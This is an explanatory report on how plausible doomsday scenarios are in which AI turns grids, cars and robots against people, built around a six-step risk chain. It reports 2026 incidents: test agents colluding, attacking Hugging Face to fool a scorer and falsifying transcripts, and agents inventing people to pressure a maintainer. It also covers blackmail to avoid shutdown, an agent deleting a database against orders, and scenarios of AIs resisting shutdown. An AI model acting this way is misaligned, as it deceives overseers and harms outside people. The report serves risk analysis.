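# Doomsday scenarios of connected infrastructure, self-driving cars and robots turning against people, and how plausible they are

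## The scenarios and what each must assume

In doomsday scenarios of connected machinery, the power grid, the internet, household devices, cars or robots fail together or attack people, usually because of an artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these scenarios come from novels and films, and a few from opinion columns and policy exercises, such as Robot Insurgency by the American research organisation RAND. The idea is older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial servants slaughter most of humanity. Many pumps, substations, cars and door locks now take commands over networks, so writers no longer have to invent the connections through which a single hostile AI could reach them.

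The scenarios depend on quite different assumptions, and the differences are clearest when the scenarios are grouped by the machines they involve.

### Five types of scenario

In a blackout scenario, the electricity stops and does not come back. Most of the harm occurs because so many other things need electricity. Marc Elsberg's German thriller *Blackout* (2012) opens with grids collapsing across Europe. People then lose petrol, telephones, cash machines and supermarket deliveries, and nuclear accidents follow.

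In dead internet scenarios, people lose communications. (The phrase also names an unrelated theory that bots write most of what appears online.) In *Leave the World Behind*, Sam Esmail's 2023 film of a novel by Rumaan Alam, two families in a Long Island house lose television, telephone and internet, and later power. Outside, an oil tanker runs aground, airliners crash, and new self-driving Teslas drive one after another into a pile-up on the expressway. One character guesses that an enemy plans to cut communications, spread confusion and covert attacks, then wait for a coup or civil war, none of which requires an AI. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), however, a machine mind forms when satellites link the world's telephone exchanges.

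Hostile household devices appear in Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011). Archos, a rogue AI, first spreads a virus to measure how people respond to aggression. A domestic robot kills a worker in a frozen yoghurt shop, and a talking doll attacks a congresswoman's daughter. "Zero Hour" follows months later, when driverless cars hunt pedestrians, lifts drop their passengers and aircraft come down on busy streets. The book then turns into a long robot war, so it covers several types of scenario.

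In Isaac Asimov's short story "Sally" (1953), set in 2057, the law allows only self-driving cars with artificial brains on the road. A businessman tries to steal such brains from a farm for retired cars, the cars chase him, and the bus he has hijacked runs him down. In the action film *The Fate of the Furious* (2017), a cyberterrorist, Cipher, takes remote control of vehicles in New York and sends them through the streets after a motorcade. In the magazine column *Where will AI strike first?*, Thomas (2026) imagines an overnight software update after which hundreds of identical self-driving cars misread the same common road situation in cities across a continent. He considers this plausible, but less likely than a market crash set off by trading software.

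The robot uprising is the oldest type of scenario and the one with the largest claims. Examples include *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* (1984), in which the defence system Skynet launches a war to exterminate humanity.

The machines in these plots also do harm for different reasons. Čapek's robots and Skynet want people dead, Cipher's cars obey a human who does, and Thomas's cars have a bug and no intentions at all. Public argument about AI tends to focus on the first case. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) presents some of the disagreement. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang finds it wholly implausible that an AI would turn on people in pursuit of its own goals, and thinks those who fear this are projecting the habits of start-up founders onto software. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points to experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown,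 but grants that these don't prove an AI will try to wipe people out. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in humans and machines, suspects that such models are playing parts learned from stories about rogue AI, but asks what difference that would make to the victims.

Mitchell's question is a good one, because a machine's motive matters less than people who argue about it assume. A car can kill just as surely whether it is obedient, faulty or resentful. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 preprint on how AI could lead to extinction or permanent collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that catastrophic risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility. It can come from misaligned AI systems, people with harmful aims, careless organisations or competitive pressure to deploy. Motive helps explain how a disaster could start, but not whether the machinery could carry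 it through.

### Six steps that every scenario needs

Every scenario, whichever machines it involves, must assume six steps: a cause, access to the machinery, a physical effect, many systems affected at once, persistence despite the human response, and deaths on the claimed scale.

The cause may be misuse, in which a person or state deliberately uses an AI to do harm; loss of control, in which an AI acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it; or an ordinary fault. Loss of control does not require a mastermind, because AI agents can overstep their bounds. These are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

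Access means that commands reach the equipment, so it matters which computers an intruder has entered. Information technology (IT) is the office and web side of an organisation, such as the computer a water company uses to prepare bills. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as the controls of a lift. The OT device that directly controls the equipment is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves, breakers or motors. A thief who copies the water company's customer records has entered its IT. The pumps keep running unless the thief also gets into the OT or the company shuts them off as a precaution.

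A harmful command is often not enough to cause physical damage, because much equipment has a safety system, such as a relay, interlock or mechanical device, that stops it before damage occurs, regardless of the main controller's commands. A passenger lift, for example, has a mechanical device that grips the guide rails if the car descends too fast, and it works without the control computer. Wilson's falling lifts therefore require both a hostile controller and the failure of that device. Some safety systems are themselves networked computers, which makes them easier to reach, so a scenario has to account for the specific safety system in the machine involved.

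The fourth step turns an accident into a doomsday, which can happen in two ways. In a common-mode failure, many machines fail together because they share one component, supplier, update or server. Unplugging an extension lead, for example, turns off the lamp, the television and the router, though none of them caused another to fail. In a cascading failure, one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail in turn, as when a closed motorway pushes its traffic onto side roads until those jam too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the two can occur together, but that simultaneous failure does not by itself demonstrate a cascade.

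Common-mode failures and cascades also need different remedies. A second pump from the same maker protects against wear in the first but not against a bug in both. Spare capacity and the ability to isolate one part from the rest help against a cascade. Thomas's cars are a pure case of common-mode failure. In Elsberg's Europe, the failure mainly cascades from electricity into everything else.

Fiction takes the most liberties with persistence, the machines' ability to keep going while operators disconnect networks, owners unplug appliances, drivers take the wheel and crews repair lines. In Clarke's story, the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites have already stopped responding to ground control. Čapek's robots, by contrast, lose the secret of making more robots when they kill their makers.

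Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI's action can have lasting consequences even if the AI stops running. Switching off the original system may leave a wider process running, or may come after the damage is done. For example, a transformer broken by an intruder stays broken after the intruder has gone. This step is therefore measured by how long the harm outlasts the response, so a harmless AI that nobody can switch off scores zero.

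The last assumption is that deaths reach the claimed scale, which varies enormously between scenarios. Thomas's scenario involves a morning of mayhem on the roads, while *Robopocalypse* involves the destruction of civilisation almost at once. The same evidence about cars might be ample support for Thomas's scenario but almost worthless as support for *Robopocalypse*.

The table lists what each type of scenario must assume at each step, before any assessment of whether those assumptions hold.

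| Step | Blackout | Dead internet | Hostile household devices | Cars as weapons | Robot uprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attack on the grid or a fault in it | An attack on shared network services or a fault in them | An AI or attacker that wants to injure people at home | A hostile AI, a hostile person or a bad update | An AI that turns on people, or a person who commands robots to |
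| Access | Reaches the OT of power stations and substations | Reaches the systems that route traffic and host services | Reaches the devices directly or through their makers' servers | Reaches steering and brakes, or the software that commands them | Reaches the robots' movement controls and any weapons |
| Physical effect | Supply stops, or equipment breaks despite its safety systems | None directly; harm arrives through services that need a connection | Heat, motion, locks or medical functions injure people despite built-in limits | Cars strike people instead of stopping | Robots can catch, overpower and kill people |
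| Many systems at once | Whole regions fail, along with their backup supplies | Separate operators and separate routes fail together | Products from many makers share a weakness | Thousands of cars act together, probably across several makes | Very large numbers of capable robots exist and share a means of control |
| Persistence | Crews cannot restore power for weeks or months | Engineers cannot restore or replace the connections | Owners cannot unplug, remove or leave the devices | Drivers, makers and police cannot stop the cars, which still have energy | Robots recharge, repair and replace themselves under attack |
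| Deaths on the claimed scale | Loss of water, heat, food and medical care kills very many | Lost coordination and disorder kill very many | Single injuries and fires add up to mass death | Collisions and blocked emergency services do the same | Killing outpaces flight, hiding and resistance |

The most demanding assumptions differ from column to column. The blackout and dead internet scenarios require individual machines only to stop working, and they depend mainly on how long the interruption lasts and how badly people need the service. The obstacle for household devices, in the fifth row, is that people can unplug them. A robot uprising requires demanding assumptions in almost every row below the first. One of them is a very large stock of capable robots, which factories and supply chains would have to produce beforehand because software can't make up for a shortage.

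### Putting the steps together

The chain has a simple arithmetic. Call one particular way of getting from cause to deaths a route. The probability of the whole route is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on to the end:

P(route) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4) × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The upright bar means "given". All six figures must refer to the same period, say ten years, and the same size of disaster.

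The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a probability of 0.5^6, or 1.6%. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the route comes to 53%. Someone who finds each step "quite likely" and someone who finds each step "a toss-up" therefore differ modestly on each step but by a factor of 34 on the whole route. One unlikely step can also make the whole route unlikely. Five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give 0.6%, so evidence about the least likely step is usually more useful than further evidence about the others.

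People commonly misuse this formula in two ways. One is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining control of at least one car in a fleet (vehicles that depend on one operator's or maker's servers) and a 5% chance of gaining control of the whole fleet. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. But anyone who controls the whole fleet also controls at least one car, so the chance of both is 5%, ten times higher. The formula gives this result if the second step is the probability of controlling the whole fleet given control of at least one car, which is 50%.

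Safeguards raise the same problem when they share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that protections that look separate may rely on the same communications, infrastructure or information, and so fail together. But success at the fourth step can make the fifth harder, because an attack that stops every car in a country will draw a faster and larger response than an attack on one car.

The number of steps can also distort the estimate. If each of the six steps is split in two and every probability stays at 0.5, the answer falls from 1.6% to 0.02%, even though the scenario is no less likely. The two halves of a step with a probability of 0.5 must still multiply to 0.5, so each should be about 0.7. A sceptic can make almost any event look impossible by splitting it into enough steps without raising the probabilities.

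The other common misuse is to forget that different routes can lead to the same disaster. A long blackout might follow from a break-in, a bad update or a physical attack on substations, so ruling out a break-in doesn't rule out a blackout. If ten routes to a disaster each have a probability of 1.6%, the probability of the disaster depends on how much they overlap. It ranges from 1.6%, if the routes always succeed together, to about 16%, the sum of the ten figures, if no two ever coincide.

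Sienicki and Sienicki also object to the choice of steps. They refuse to multiply general factors such as capability, autonomy and access into one risk score, because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. Yet an AI with no connection to any machine can still do harm if a person acts on what it writes. The objection is fair, and it means that access is a necessary step in the six-step chain only if it includes access through a deceived or willing human.

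### From serious harm to extinction

The last step of the chain, from serious damage to human extinction, is the largest and is easy to overlook. Many people writing about AI show that something could cause serious damage, then write as if they had shown that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki built their analysis around keeping the two claims separate.

The scenarios differ in their endpoints. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may perhaps live in comfort. Under these definitions, a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count as extinction.

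In the rest of this report, "catastrophe" means a very large loss of life or function from which society recovers, and "extinction" means that nobody survives.

An argument for extinction, unlike one for catastrophe, must therefore name a further mechanism that reaches everyone. The failure of one or several grids does not, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and in some cases could adapt after modern institutions had gone. The preprint applies the same test to infrastructure in general, where neither widespread failure nor a failure to recover by a particular date is enough to show that the outcome is permanent.

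The paper sorts the evidence into three levels by distance from observation: mechanisms that people have observed, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. Each step away from observation needs its own assumptions and argument. For example, people have observed that cars accept new software from their makers' servers. The claim that a hostile update could send a whole fleet into crowds is an extrapolation, which one can test piece by piece against how cars are built. The claim that such an event could leave nobody alive belongs to the third level. Evidence that cars accept remote updates doesn't support that claim, which would need some mechanism that reached people who live nowhere near a road.

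They also calculate the probability of an existential outcome as the sum of two parts. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that such a catastrophe brings a permanent loss. With made-up figures of 10% and 1%, this part is 0.1%. The second is the probability of reaching a permanent loss without a catastrophe, for example by slowly surrendering decisions to machines. Leaving out the second part amounts to assuming that it is zero.

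Tracking the middle figure alone can be misleading, because it can rise while the total risk falls. If better backup power prevented most of the recoverable blackouts, the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average, so a catastrophe that did happen would be more likely to be permanent.

The preprint is conceptual. It runs no experiments and offers no estimate of its own for any of these quantities, but it is useful for showing which evidence an argument still lacks. A worried reader may object that its demand for evidence favors optimists too much, since nobody can observe an extinction in advance and evidence for the outermost level will always be thin. The preprint does accept that intermediate steps can be studied before any extinction, and it does not treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. These steps can be inspected for grids, cars and robots, because the equipment exists,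 some of it has already failed or been attacked, and its makers know a good deal about how it breaks.

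## What could set it off: an attacker, an AI acting on its own, or a fault

Of the six steps, the cause is the one with the most recent evidence to support it. In the second half of 2026, saboteurs attacked substations in Germany, and AI agents being tested broke into a real company's computers. There is much less evidence that an attacker or AI would aim for a disaster on the scale of the scenarios, or that any cause would continue until it produced one.

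Misuse, loss of control and ordinary faults can overlap. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts bad AI outcomes into families that can occur together, including catastrophic misuse and loss of control. For example, a state might release a cyberweapon that it cannot recall. The distinction is still useful because each cause is limited by different things. The threat of retaliation may deter a government, but it won't prevent a faulty forecast.

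### Who would attack, and what holds them back

Governments have the clearest reasons to disrupt another country's infrastructure. *Defending the United States Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Wallace, Wingfield and colleagues, RAND, 2024) describes a hypothetical campaign meant to constrain American decisions, disrupt military deployment and cause hardship for civilians. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Beijing could combine long-standing access to networks with selective disruption and manipulated data to slow American mobilisation while leaving doubt about who was responsible.

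American analysts invented both attackers, so the attackers' aims are evidence of what a government might sensibly want, but not of what any government has decided. Those aims are limited. A government that wants to delay troop ships for a month would gain little from leaving a continent without electricity for a year, and it would lose much of its own trade.

Outside war, the risk of retaliation gives attackers another reason to hold back. They can hope to stay anonymous, but anonymity probably protects them less as the attack gets bigger. In a war-game report that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, one private security firm blamed the Russian government for a severe cyberattack, another blamed activists, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. The uncertainty made the players slower and more tentative, but the attack was so severe that some of them were willing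 to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating anyway. An attacker planning a national blackout could not count on the uncertainty that protects smaller operations.

The historical record is mixed on how well deterrence works. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as difficult to deter and liable to invite escalation, but says it has not yet escalated beyond cyberspace. Deterrence may not be the only reason. In *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, Sulmeyer writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work around complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts. Cyber operations have therefore rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected.

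AI most directly eases the shortage of experts. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty targets and had automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which a publicly available agent completed complex hacking tasks with prompts that required no real knowledge of the subject. The researchers add that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone do not measure. AI less clearly makes the effects of an attack easier to predict, and a government that cannot predict them has to worry about its allies, its trade and its own networks.

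People with less to lose from retaliation are harder to deter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors seeking to cause a catastrophe. Some people who are hard to deter would not want a catastrophe. A criminal demanding a ransom, for instance, needs a victim who can still pay, but a terrorist group might have no such reason to limit the damage.

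Some people are willing to attack infrastructure, and they do not need AI to do it. The news site Machine reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) that two German substations were physically attacked within hours of each other. The first attack temporarily shut down one generating unit in Brandenburg. The second, near Cologne, knocked out five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors, but the wider electricity supply remained stable. Investigators had not established who was responsible and were considering both foreign actors and political extremists. The attackers had the motive and the access, and they achieved some physical effect, but the harm did not spread or last.

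A weapon that acts without an operator would weaken some of these restraints. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous AI cyberweapons could credibly lead to catastrophe. A government weighs the risk of retaliation when it decides whether to launch, but if the weapon then picks its own targets, fear of retaliation no longer restrains each further step. A limited attack could then become a wider one that nobody chose. The argument depends on a weapon that can operate for long periods without its makers and still do damage, and no government is known to have used one.

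### AI agents that reached real systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case of AI agents attacking a real organisation on their own initiative. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores agents on hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given these looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software service and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

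The agents were trying to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, concludes that the attack seemed primarily motivated by learning how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers they needed. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built. Some joined the attack after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

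The damage was the break-in. The agents did not need to injure anyone or disable machinery to get a better score, and METR does not attribute either aim to them. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

The evidence for this account has weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators report that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed. The exact numbers are uncertain, but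 the scale and motive are fairly well supported because the investigators had both the attacking agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included at least one such action. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort.

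In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another person who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. The agents had been active since 25 July, three days before AISI's security alert. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm, but it considered the margin narrow in several cases because avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

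AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not escape from anything. It is also unclear how far they understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute regarded this as its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

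Anthropic has also reported incidents. AISI sees a shift in the risk across these incidents, OpenAI's and its own. It says harm may come from capable agents in research settings that act beyond their authorised scope, as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models.

The Hugging Face and AISI incidents arose in hacking tests, where breaking into a computer is the assignment, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent doing office work would do the same. An incident that came to light in September is harder to discount because the task was fairly ordinary. Machine reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed web research to do and used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites. The incident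 did little harm, but it involved the same kind of unsanctioned cooperation as the hacking tests.

### Harm without malice

These incidents fit an argument researchers made long before 2026. An AI agent searches for actions that bring its goal closer. Some of those actions harm people, and nothing steers the agent away from them unless its goal or a safeguard takes that harm into account. A more capable agent finds more such actions, including some its designers never thought to forbid. So a competent agent with an incomplete goal can harm people without any wish to hurt them.

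AISI explains its own incident similarly. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and the deception was a by-product of its attempts to solve the challenge. A badly written task contributed, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

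A second part of the argument is that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful, such as obtaining resources or avoiding being switched off. An agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research list it among the hypotheses for how an AI's behaviour could come to depart from what people intended.

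The argument explains harm that an AI does in pursuit of a goal, so it is relevant to power grids only when interfering with them would serve that goal. Attacking a power station would not have raised the ExploitGym agents' scores. The argument does apply when the goal concerns the grid itself. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux of RAND (2025), which Stix and colleagues summarise, American utilities give AI systems control over balancing supply and demand. The AIs find that blackouts reduce demand very effectively, and they use them only for that purpose. They make the blackouts longer and more frequent, restrict battery production when people start buying batteries, and eventually block human intervention.

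People who accept this argument still disagree about how alarming the July attack was. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader commented that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. That explanation seems right but isn't especially reassuring, because companies want agents that try very hard, and the same persistence would be dangerous in an agent with access to more important systems.

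### Whether anyone has lost control yet

Whether people have lost control of an AI depends on how loss of control is defined. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably covers an AI that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The agents in AISI's tests did not come close to meeting that definition, since the institute stopped them within an hour of noticing.

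The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. To do so, Axios adds, an AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

That edition appeared in February 2026, before the July incidents, which bear on some items in the list more than others. The agents gained access to real systems and made some attempt to hide what they were doing. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and in AISI's tests an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. The incidents are much weaker evidence about long-term planning or resistance to shutdown, because they lasted only days and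 the main AISI agent stopped when its operators ended the run.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. If that is right, fiction about a single catastrophic day gives a poor picture of the danger, although a gradual loss of control could leave infrastructure exposed to a sudden failure later.

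### Would an AI cut off its own electricity?

A common objection to the blackout scenario is that an AI that destroyed the grid would also destroy the data centres it runs on. The dependence is real and growing. According to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, it is reasonable to expect data centres to use about 10% of American electricity within this decade. On-site generators can keep a data centre running for a while, but they need fuel deliveries, and the AI would also need people to replace failed chips and repair cooling systems.

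The objection holds only for an AI that plans far ahead, needs to keep running, depends on people to maintain its hardware, and would lose that hardware in the blackout it causes.

An outage might be partial. In the RAND grid scenario, the AIs ration electricity rather than destroy the supply, and Stix and colleagues model the shortfall as only 5 to 15% of demand. In another scenario from their collection, by Barnett and Gillen (2024), an AI copies itself to data centres around the world so that it could survive the loss of any one region.

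An agent might also be short-sighted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were on runs that ended within days, and some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cares only about its score has no reason to protect the electricity it would need next month. Self-preservation also doesn't apply when a person gives the orders, since an attacker may not care what happens to the AI afterwards.

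Finally, an AI might wait until it no longer needed people. Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that kills humanity in mid-2030, once people get too much in its way. It releases biological weapons, then uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Much of the objection still holds, because an AI that waits has good reason to leave the power stations intact. The AI would also need robots that could mine, build and repair without human help.

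Each reply to the objection keeps an attack possible only by changing the scenario. A partial outage leaves much of the power supply running. A short-sighted agent has no plan to stop crews from restoring power, so its blackout would last only if the initial attack did lasting damage. If the attacker is human, we again have to ask what that person would gain. A patient AI could threaten extinction, but probably not through a blackout. The objection therefore doesn't show that AI will never attack the grid, but it does make a deliberate, permanent and worldwide blackout by an AI acting for itself one of the less plausible scenarios.

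### Faults in the AI that helps run infrastructure

An AI can also cause harm through an ordinary error, and the danger depends mainly on what people have allowed it to do. In electricity grids it mostly forecasts and advises. CSIS describes tools that predict demand from minutes to days ahead, estimate the output of wind and solar farms, detect anomalies, and calculate how much power a line can safely carry in the current weather. In a survey by the International Energy Agency, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% for daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to keep it advisory.

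That preference puts several barriers between an error and a blackout. Suppose a model underestimates tomorrow evening's demand. The operators schedule too few power stations and see the shortage as demand rises. They can then start reserve plants, buy power from neighbours or, as a last resort, disconnect some customers in turn. A bad forecast does not switch anything off by itself, but it can be expensive, and on a very hot or cold day it could contribute to local blackouts.

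Human review protects less when the reviewer cannot check the AI's advice. CSIS warns that AI systems behave as black boxes, so operators have difficulty verifying their outputs before acting on them, and that faulty or poorly trained models could make reliability problems worse. A shared model would add the risk of a common-mode failure. If many utilities bought the same forecasting tool, one error might leave them all short of power on the same evening and unable to buy from one another.

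AI is closer to direct control in "virtual power plants", in which software coordinates rooftop solar panels, car chargers, thermostats and industrial equipment as if they were one power station. A human operator cannot approve thousands or millions of small adjustments in real time, so the software has to make them. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. At that size, a faulty instruction would be a problem for the whole grid.

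The clearest example of an AI agent doing serious damage by mistake comes from office software. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The instruction did not remove the agent's permission to delete the data. The same mistake is possible wherever an agent has more access than its task requires. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that disruptive and damaging incidents may become a persistent feature as companies and governments build agents into complex systems.

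Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an AI has, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They argue that AI would still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of giving it the right goals. Unless the chance of a malfunction is zero, every deployment adds risk, and a serious event should be expected eventually.

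The logic holds if society stays in that state indefinitely, but "eventually" could mean soon or in the very distant future. If such an event has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented p of 5%, the probability over 20 years is 64%. With a p of 0.01%, it is 0.2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate p. The general rate of software errors would be far too high an estimate, because most malfunctions stop a system from working rather than turn it against its operators.

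### The "CyberChain Reaction" scenario

"CyberChain Reaction" is Kalra and Boudreaux's most detailed scenario of a failure across many kinds of infrastructure. Organisations quickly adopt a defensive AI because it dramatically reduces successful attacks, and by 2027 many sectors use it. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security, treats human delay as a risk, and locks administrators out of their own systems. It interprets attempts to shut it down as attacks and tightens the restrictions. Hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically, and the United States must ask for foreign aid. Recovery is slow because the AI remains in backups and in firmware (the permanent software inside devices).

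The early steps are the most convincing. The AI's goal is incomplete, because making a system unusable would also make it very secure in a narrow sense. The AI does not have to break in, because its customers have given it the access that security software needs. Many sectors use the same product, so they could all fail together for the same reason (a common-mode failure). The harm does not depend on damaging equipment, so safety systems that protect against such damage would not prevent it. Some might add to it by shutting machinery down when its controls stopped responding properly.

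The scenario is less plausible in assuming that the lockout would last. The AI would need to have got into the firmware and backups of organisations that use different equipment, and no organisation could have kept a clean copy out of its reach. A large AI model also needs powerful computers, so an organisation that disconnected its network would often cut the local security software off from the model directing it. The locked accounts would stay locked, and technicians might have to rebuild machines one by one, which would be slow and costly. But once cut off, the AI could no longer respond to their repairs.

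Very few people have worked through a scenario like this in detail. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Two of the 12 concerned the disruption of critical infrastructure, and both came from Kalra and Boudreaux. The small number of scenarios doesn't mean that such an event is unlikely.

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of "CyberChain Reaction" at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range based on two hurricanes. They compared it with a severe hurricane because both close ports and disrupt hospitals and transport. The lower bound, $1.28 trillion, is their estimate of what Hurricane Sandy would have cost if it had hit the whole United States as hard as it hit the 22 million people affected in New York and New Jersey in 2012. The upper bound is based on Hurricane Maria, which caused $90 billion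 of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the territory's annual economic output. Applying that percentage to US annual output of $29.18 trillion gives $25.4 trillion.

The midpoint depends heavily on Maria, which gives the upper bound. That bound is about 20 times the lower one, so it accounts for 95% of the midpoint. The geometric mean, which is more commonly used for figures so far apart, would be about $5.7 trillion.

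The comparison is also doubtful. Much of a hurricane's cost comes from replacing wrecked houses, roads and power lines, and a software lockout doesn't destroy those. In other ways, the comparison may understate the harm of a lockout. Damage figures can leave out much of the output lost while businesses are closed, and Puerto Rico could receive help from the mainland, whereas a national lockout would leave no unaffected part of the country to send help.

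A rough check on lost output suggests that $13.3 trillion is high. It equals all American economic output for 166 days, or half of it for about 11 months. Losing half of normal output for one month would cost the country about $1.2 trillion, close to the figure based on Sandy. The estimate also seems inconsistent with others in the same study. Stix and colleagues put the worldwide cost of the COVID-19 pandemic at $14.4 trillion, only slightly more. They put the cost of the RAND grid scenario, with three months of electricity shortages in both the United States and the European Union, at $2.26 trillion, because they calculated it by multiplying the missing electricity by an estimate of its value to customers.

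Kalra and Boudreaux present these figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations and invite others to improve on them. The range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion is more informative than its midpoint. Narrowing it would require specifying how long the lockout lasts, and they specify only that recovery is slow.

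## Can AI break into the systems that run machinery?

In laboratory tests in 2026, AI agents got from the edge of a network into industrial controls and moved real equipment. That year, attackers disrupted water utilities in the United States and shut down a British power plant, but the damage stayed local and AI's part in it is mostly unproven. AI's effect on access, the second step of the chain, depends on how well a site separates its machines from its other computers and how much an attacker has to know about those machines.

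### From the office to the pump

An intruder who gets into a water company's IT network, for example with a stolen password, must still reach its OT network to control a pump. A well-designed site separates the two with firewalls and an intermediate zone, and lets only a few computers exchange data between them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, writes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks had no such divisions. In well-divided networks, the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to detect and manage.

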